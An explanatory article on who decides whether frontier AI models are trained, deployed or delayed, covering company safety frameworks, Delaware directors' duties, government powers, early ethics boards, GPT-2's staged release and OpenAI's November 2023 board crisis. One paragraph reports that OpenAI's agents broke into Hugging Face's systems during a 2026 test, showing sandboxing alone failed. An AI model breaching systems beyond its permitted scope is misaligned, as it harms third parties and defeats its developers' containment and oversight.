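# Who controls frontier AI decisions: company boards, governments and the delay of profitable products for safety

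## Who can stop an AI model from being trained or released

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Only a few companies can afford to build one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else, while Google and Meta also run older businesses. Someone at each company has to decide whether to train a new model, whether to let staff use it and whether to release it to customers. Delaying a release costs money because the model earns little in the meantime and rivals keep working. Governments buy these models for soldiers and intelligence analysts, among others, and have some power to forbid a release or demand access. Since about 2014, companies and states have argued over whether anyone gives up profit for safety, whether governments limit their own military uses, and who decides when companies and governments disagree.

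### From training to release

A model is a file of numbers called weights. In pretraining, a large cluster of computers adjusts the weights for weeks or months until the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the weights towards whatever scored well. Training is technically simple to stop. Engineers halt the run, keep the last saved copy and resume from it later, though the company loses time and the use of expensive machines. In 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic delayed pretraining new models by six weeks.

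Companies begin testing a model while it is still being trained, under a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated tests with warning levels fixed in advance, then call in experts, outside evaluators or a laboratory study if they need more evidence. They check whether the model has reached either of two thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new kind of threat without ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on capability, since users later find ways to get more out of a model than the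 testers did, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence than a worrying one.

It is no longer reasonable to assume that a model can do irreversible harm only after release. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone (walling a model off from other systems). It now holds that frontier models should be trained without live internet access.

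The next stage is usually internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) expected companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them, because the most valuable work for these systems is AI research. A company can switch off such a model immediately, but it cannot as easily take back the code the model has written or the successor it has helped to train.

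Outsiders see little of how AI companies decide to deploy models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with drug development, where companies must give the US regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", and a year later *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found that the public knew far less about these decisions than about releases. OpenAI, at least, has since reported controls on internal deployment. It says that by November 2026 it required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and that it monitored every internal deployment that used tools.

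A company can release a model in stages. In a restricted release, it chooses the users or blocks some capabilities. It usually also hosts the model on computers it controls, so customers can send requests but never hold the weights. The company can then tighten the filters, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It cannot take back what users have already obtained, such as a working attack on a piece of software or a set of answers that a rival can use to train its own model. After a general release, the company can still restrict or withdraw a hosted model, but doing so is harder because other businesses have built products on it.

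Developers have the least control over models whose weights they have openly published, because they cannot shut those models off. Anyone who has downloaded the file can copy it, run it privately and train away its refusals, and the developer can only take down its own copy. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this. Publishing the weights of an existing model can trigger a fresh review, and testers should try the kind of further training an attacker would attempt. The review and testing have to happen before publication.

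### The chain of decision inside a company

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company makes these decisions. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members, and can decide without the group, which the appendix says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

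New laws have added to this chain without replacing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers back to the same appendix. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it gives the board of an Irish subsidiary oversight for European purposes. These details may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

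Nobody is formally required to act on a warning from the safety staff, but it matters if it reaches someone with the authority to stop the model in time. A board that learns of a problem during testing can hold the model back at modest cost, but it cannot withdraw the weights once they are public.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The Trust has no financial stake and elects some of the directors. But this rule comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary and revised eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

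In most corporations, shareholders elect the board. They vote by the share, and founders sometimes get extra votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation elects the board. These electors rarely decide whether a particular model is trained or released, but they can replace the people who do.

### What the law asks of directors

Directors owe their corporation a fiduciary duty, which means they must act with care and loyalty. For American AI companies, the details usually come from Delaware law, which governs many corporations headquartered in California.

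Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule. If shareholders sue over a decision, the judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The judge does not consider whether the decision was wise unless the shareholders overcome that presumption, for instance by showing that a director stood to gain personally or that the board decided without looking at the facts.

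If the board of an ordinary corporation postpones a lucrative model for six months because its testers are worried, the directors should be able to connect the delay to shareholders' long-run interests. A disaster would bring lawsuits, lost customers and hostile legislation. If shareholders sued over the delay, the directors would very probably win. A board that listened to the same testers, asked sensible questions and released the model anyway would very probably win too.

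The duty of oversight, which the Delaware Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case of 1996, comes closest to compelling caution. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In the leading modern case, a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, after a lethal listeria outbreak, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the alleged failure as a lack of reasonable monitoring of a "mission critical" matter. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a company whose operations run through AI agents may be in a comparable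 position if its board has no system for learning about the agents' risks. This is an analogy, though a fairly natural one for a company whose main product is the agents.

Claims that directors failed in their duty of oversight are hard to win. Sidley's *Board’s Good-Faith Oversight of “Mission Critical” Risks Insulates Directors from “Caremark” Claim* (2022) counted five that survived a motion to dismiss in the three years from 2019, after decades in which they rarely did. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (2022), a board is protected if it creates a reasonable reporting system and monitors it in good faith. The duty requires directors to find out about dangers but seldom determines how they must respond, except that they may not knowingly have the company break the law, however profitable that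 would be. A statute forbidding a release would therefore bind the board in a way that a safety team's concerns do not.

Both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. No court had ruled on this balancing duty until July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case. A public benefit corporation short of money had accepted a loan from two existing investors. The loan could raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other shareholders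 sued the directors who had negotiated it. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value for shareholders in a sale of control. The judge held that these directors could not make that their sole aim, and dismissed the suit. Under the statute, directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

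That is generous protection for a board that wants to delay a model. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* had argued that Anthropic's board could dismiss its chief executive, openly expect shareholders to lose heavily as a result, and still win in court, provided it had considered their interests through a reasonable process. The ruling makes this more plausible but doesn't settle it, because the plaintiffs complained about money and the judge never had to weigh a public benefit against profit. The protection also covers a board that decides in favour of revenue.

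Who can sue directors matters as much as what duties they owe. Oversight claims belong to the corporation, so in practice a shareholder brings them on its behalf. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth. In a private company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a 2 percent stake is worth billions, so a stock market listing would let many more investors sue. Members of the public cannot sue this way. Directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit, a rule already in the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018). Someone injured by a model may have an ordinary claim for damages against the company, but only after the injury.

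A nonprofit parent has no shareholders, and investors in the company it controls have no vote on its board. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general normally enforces those duties. Such a parent can put safety ahead of revenue more freely than any other owner. If it fails to do so, the public depends largely on the attorney general, a single elected or appointed official, to object.

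### What governments can do

The US government has several ways to influence these decisions, and most of them were not designed for AI:

- Buying or refusing to buy: an agency can set terms for a supplier, cancel its contract or shut it out of government work.
- Statute: a legislature can require tests, reports or a licence, and can forbid a release.
- Export controls: the Commerce Department can restrict foreign nationals' access to a technology, including those inside the United States.
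- The Defense Production Act: under this law of 1950 the president can make companies put government orders first, which suits forcing supply better than stopping it.
- Liability: courts can make a developer pay for harm, too late for that release but perhaps in time for the next.
- Investigation: regulators, attorneys general and congressional committees can demand documents and testimony.

Legislation is the most direct of these and, at the federal level, the least developed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed licences for frontier models and enforcement powers for supervisors. In September 2026, Congress had still not enacted a federal framework, though California had just adopted rules on independent audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The companies themselves ask for some legislation. OpenAI wrote in *A Blueprint for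 a Federal Framework* that the pace of AI innovation "should not be left to any one lab". But according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the same proposal would have the federal testing centre evaluate models and recommend safeguards without power to approve or block them, leaving the decision to release with the company.

### Formal and practical power

The powers described so far are formal rights to decide under a law, a charter or a contract. Practical power is the ability to carry out a decision and prevent its reversal, and people without the formal right to decide often hold it. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days. Researchers can reduce a company's value by resigning together. Investors can decline to fund the next training run, and a cloud provider may own the computers needed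 for it. A large customer can demand a release date, but customers can also depend on the company. An agency that has built its work around one supplier's model will find it awkward to drop that supplier.

Rivals also have practical power over a company's decisions, though no formal role in them, because their releases can lead it to relax its safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other company.

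A decision to train, release, delay or withdraw a model can look different depending on which of these powers one examines, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each decision.

1. Who held the formal power to decide, and under what law, charter or contract?
2. Who prevailed? This may be someone with no formal power at all.
3. What was given up? Lost revenue, a cancelled contract and idle computers all count, but a delay costs little if the product was not ready anyway.
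4. What evidence supports the stated reason? A company that cites safety may also be short of computing capacity or glad of the publicity. Anthropic, for instance, said that it had decided on its six-week delay independently of any security incidents, while TechCrunch, as InfoCom relayed it, linked OpenAI's pause to a series of them. Documents from before the decision, or findings by examiners whom the company does not control, are better evidence than an announcement.

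## 2014 to 2022: ethics boards, capped profits and the first withheld models

The earliest attempts to take decisions about AI out of ordinary commercial hands came mostly from the founders of the laboratories themselves.

### DeepMind's ethics board

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The sale reportedly came with a condition that Google create an ethics board, though Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* could not say what that meant. The sale was a good time to ask for such a condition because Facebook had reportedly wanted DeepMind too, and founders with more than one potential buyer have bargaining power that they largely lose once they sign and become the buyer's employees.

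The public never learned much about the board. Three years later, The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reported that senior staff had confirmed the board existed, but that DeepMind refused to tell the newspaper who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had even met. According to Futurism's summary of a 2019 article in *1843*, a magazine of The Economist, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, and Google did not. If so, the founders had kept some formal say over AGI after selling the company. But outsiders can't hold anyone to an agreement they have never seen, and the board is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed any project.

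According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders also sought a firmer arrangement. One idea was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control AI that powerful. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior executives from Google, which stood to profit, would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

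Google had little reason to agree to anything else. It owned DeepMind outright and paid for its work. The Verge Today reported that DeepMind's filings for 2019 showed losses of £477 million, and argued that Google could not grant anything like nonprofit status if it wanted a return on its money. The founders could still have resigned, which would have hurt Google, but Google would have kept the technology. A safeguard that depends on founders also lasts only as long as they keep their posts. Hassabis gave up his post as CEO in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

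### Google's advisory council

Google also sought outside advice. In 2018, amid staff protests over Project Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, it adopted a set of AI principles. On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people who would help apply the principles to hard cases such as facial recognition. They included a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former US deputy secretary of state, and Google planned four meetings that year.

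Within a week, Time reported, one person had declined an invitation to join the council and Google staff had petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The same month it reportedly disbanded a British panel that had reviewed DeepMind's health work since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

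The council could not have stopped a product even if it had survived, because Walker's announcement offered its members discussions and a published summary but no right to block anything. Google's employees prevailed despite having no formal say over the council's membership, but they were objecting to that membership, not to a product.

### OpenAI's Charter and the profit cap

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Despite its worries about AGI, it meant to build the technology itself. Clark (2018), then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House subcommittee that much of OpenAI's research aimed to push the frontiers of AI capabilities.

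OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, the same month as that testimony. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

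OpenAI itself would have judged whether the condition for it to stop competing and help a rival had been met. Its leaders would have had to conclude, with limited knowledge of the rival's unpublished work, that the rival was ahead, probably close to success and careful enough to deserve help. They would have had to say so when OpenAI's own work looked most valuable, and no outsider had a clear right to compel them. The promise applied only to a project OpenAI trusted, so it did not cover a race against a careless rival, which is arguably more dangerous.

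OpenAI did not invoke the clause in these years. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) found no mention of stepping aside in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. In that document, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could still mean a delay, but no set condition would trigger it, and OpenAI no longer promises to help a competitor win.

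Donations did not cover OpenAI's computing costs. In March 2019 the organization said it would need to invest billions of dollars and announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper this was the strongest safeguard of the period, because the board could have refused any release and investors could not have voted the board out.

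The cap itself did something different. OpenAI limited its first investors to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. So someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion:

| Total return on the stake | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

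An investor whose return is capped at $1 billion gains nothing beyond that amount. Until then, the investor gains as much from each extra dollar as an ordinary shareholder would, and has the same reason to want a product released early. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later explained that the company wanted to avoid an incentive to capture value without bound and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The cap makes sense for that purpose once a company is enormously profitable, but it does very little before then.

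The 100-fold cap was so high that it would not have reduced the return DeepMind's early investors made when the company was sold. They earned 5,000 percent, or about 51 times their money, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in *1843*. TechCrunch could see why some people thought the new structure was "limited" in name only.

*Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI negotiated the cap with each later investor, and that Altman said in 2021 it was down to "single digits". The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, the cap would double in under four years. OpenAI's later restructuring allowed unlimited returns, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

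### GPT-2

In February 2019, a month before it created the capped-profit company, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on text from 8 million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) and could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, which was new. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published only a much smaller version.

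OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was the right one, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected partners studied the full model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million (at first given as 117 million) |
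| May | 355 million (at first given as 345 million) |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had first selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that the findings made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement.

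Synced (2019) reported the final release of GPT-2 on 5 November. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make the model produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI nevertheless reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

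One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model deserves some suspicion. Readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version already public, and OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release. But the 774-million version had scored well above the 355-million one, which scored 6.07. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor can approve a long series of small increases without considering whether it would have approved the total increase at once.

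Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the early reaction to the decision among academics in the field as largely negative, and reported the charge that OpenAI was withholding the model only to generate media hype. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether withholding was right but objected to how OpenAI had done it, because it saw a risk in hinting at dangers without backing them up.

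Others thought the delay was useless or even harmful. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open version, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools available for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the work was easy to copy but thought the delay might set a useful precedent for later models.

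OpenAI, too, defended withholding GPT-2 as a way to set a precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of handling high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it implies that GPT-2 itself may not have needed holding back. Altman has since called the worry "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each.

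It is hard to settle whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity. The decision drew a lot of attention, but nine months of partner studies and published results is more work than a publicity stunt needs. In March 2019 OpenAI said it was concentrating on technology rather than commercial products, so it had no GPT-2 sales to lose. A year later it sold access to its next model, GPT-3, over the internet and kept the weights. From then on, withholding weights protected a product as well as the public, so it is much weaker evidence of a company's motives.

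OpenAI also decided alone which outsiders could test GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose such testers, partly because they may fear losing early access if they publish something unflattering. The board would have made the evidence more trustworthy, but it could not have prevented a release.

### The first Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

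Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, the month it launched Claude, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had started offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

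In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper about a conversational assistant with up to 52 billion parameters, so the company had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT. The evidence that it withheld the chatbot for safety is weaker. That account comes from Anthropic, after the fact, when the company was starting to sell Claude and had an interest in appearing careful, and no outside examiner reviewed the decision. Anthropic was also small and may not have had the staff or computers to serve the public in 2022.

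If the account is right, Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, a bigger sacrifice than anyone else made in this period, though it could not have known that. It held Claude back because it worried about setting off a race, and that reason no longer applied once a rival had released something similar. The release therefore depended on what competitors did, whatever Anthropic's own tests showed about Claude's safety.

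Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, caution cost AI companies little because almost nobody was making much money from these models. DeepMind depended on Google's subsidies, OpenAI's investors were nowhere near a 100-fold return, and Claude had no customers. An ethics board or a profit cap could exist for years without anyone having to choose between it and a large sum of money. ChatGPT's release showed every company how many people wanted such a product and how quickly a competitor could win them.

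Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it generally. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, an interview published soon after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis argued against moving fast. He apparently reacted differently in private. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby recalls him saying "This is war" in the week ChatGPT went viral, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a second-hand summary of an interview with Mallaby.

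In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Two years earlier, Hassabis had told his staff that DeepMind would not get its autonomy.

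## November 2023: the OpenAI board dismisses its chief executive and reverses itself

On Friday 17 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which they had the legal right to do. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

The best evidence about these events is sworn testimony from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Several witnesses had interests of their own, and some of them now run rival companies.

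### Four votes out of six

The board had six members that week. Altman, president Greg Brockman (who also chaired the board) and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. Sutskever joined the outsiders against Altman and Brockman.

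The board still controlled the whole company, as it had since 2019. The directors gave one reason for the dismissal, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said hindered them in doing their job (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no examples.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of directors left. At the request of the three independent directors, he then wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those three, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would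 "find a way to make them disappear".

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board dismisses Altman, removes Brockman as chairman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| Saturday 18 | Altman and the directors discuss his return. |
| Sunday 19 | The talks fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch, in Murati's place. Microsoft offers Altman and his colleagues jobs. |
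| Monday 20 | Most of the staff, including Sutskever, sign a letter threatening to leave. |
| Tuesday 21 | The board agrees to rehire Altman and Brockman. |

Three senior people besides Brockman resigned on the first day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

### How the decision came undone

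The most visible damage came from the letter in which employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg.

The letter was partly Altman's idea. In text messages from the trial, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, he told Murati around midnight on Sunday that "you all just need to get a petition of everyone saying they will quit". He had just called their plan the "best shot to get company back and keep people". By early Monday, Murati reported nearly 500 signatures.

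Altman's part in it doesn't make the signatures insincere, but they are weaker evidence of support for him than their number suggests. Employees could sign without yet having to leave, and refusing was awkward once most colleagues had agreed. Some people also signed for reasons other than confidence in Altman. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

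Microsoft made the threat believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him. Early on Monday, Murati asked Nadella to confirm that every OpenAI employee could have a job at a new Microsoft subsidiary on the same pay. She added that her side was removing this assurance from the public letter and telling people privately. Nadella replied, "that is right". The offer meant that hundreds of people could resign together and continue their work without risking their income or having to find another laboratory with enough computers.

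OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and for the computing power it needed to build its models. Microsoft had committed $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that much of it was due as computing credit. The board could remove its chief executive, but OpenAI couldn't easily train another model without Microsoft's support. Altman understood this, and told Murati that if the plan to win the company back failed, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip".

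Nadella denied in court that he had pressured the board to restore Altman, according to Republic World's *Amateur City*. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reported that he acknowledged helping Altman return. Both statements could be true if Nadella never made an explicit threat. But he didn't need to make one, because his job offer had already given the directors a strong reason to bring Altman back.

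Microsoft had its own reasons to want the matter settled. According to Exame's Brazilian report *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026), Nadella testified that by investing in OpenAI, Microsoft had outsourced much of its core AI development and created a "massive dependency". It couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. Hiring OpenAI's staff would have rescued some of that investment, but restoring the old arrangement was simpler.

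Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It is hard to say how many signed for this reason, since few would admit it and most had other reasons too. Sutskever, who held a stake, testified that he had not worried about losing it. His lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

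The directors helped their opponents by not explaining themselves. Nadella said that their statement was not enough for a company so closely tied to OpenAI, and that they could have told him what the incidents were. Murati also pressed them for a fuller justification. The directors may have been protecting their sources or following legal advice, but employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and a board that had offered only a single sentence about his candour.

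The board also misjudged how the staff would take its idea of the mission. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. This is a defensible reading of the Charter, since a nonprofit that exists to make AGI safe could in principle decide to shut down its own laboratory. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but thought the answer that week was definitely no. In practice, if the staff had moved to Microsoft, much of the same research would have continued there, outside the authority of any nonprofit board.

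Under the settlement, Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, with the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other initial members. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. The old directors won some concessions, as Altman stayed off the board for more than three months and an outside law firm investigated what had happened. But they fully reversed the dismissal, using the same legal authority they had used to make it.

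### What the directors knew

The directors have mostly described a loss of trust. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the board doubted whether it could believe what he told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati, who later co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported, but she wanted him to stay. Altman told the jury he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

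These accounts agree, but they are less independent than they look. Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots in his memo from Murati. He accused Altman of lying to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, without speaking to Kwon. He also repeated a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, and Sutskever did not check it with that executive. Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said that it had not occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI when he testified and thought that the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate his complaints about its chief executive.

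OpenAI's lawyers suggested a less flattering background to the dismissal. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed removing her from the board, which Sutskever at one point supported. On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the merger and that he was very unhappy about it. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

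However, a plot to hand OpenAI to Anthropic is a poor explanation. Sutskever had wanted Altman out since before the article existed, and he opposed the merger. He also did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or the reverse. More plausibly, the directors had no good plan for running OpenAI without Altman and considered a rather desperate one.

### What was and was not shown about safety

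Three of the complaints concern how OpenAI released its products.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board was not told about ChatGPT in advance and learned of the launch from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication to the board. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account fits Toner's. In management's defence, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built it on an existing series of models and did not expect it to become so popular.

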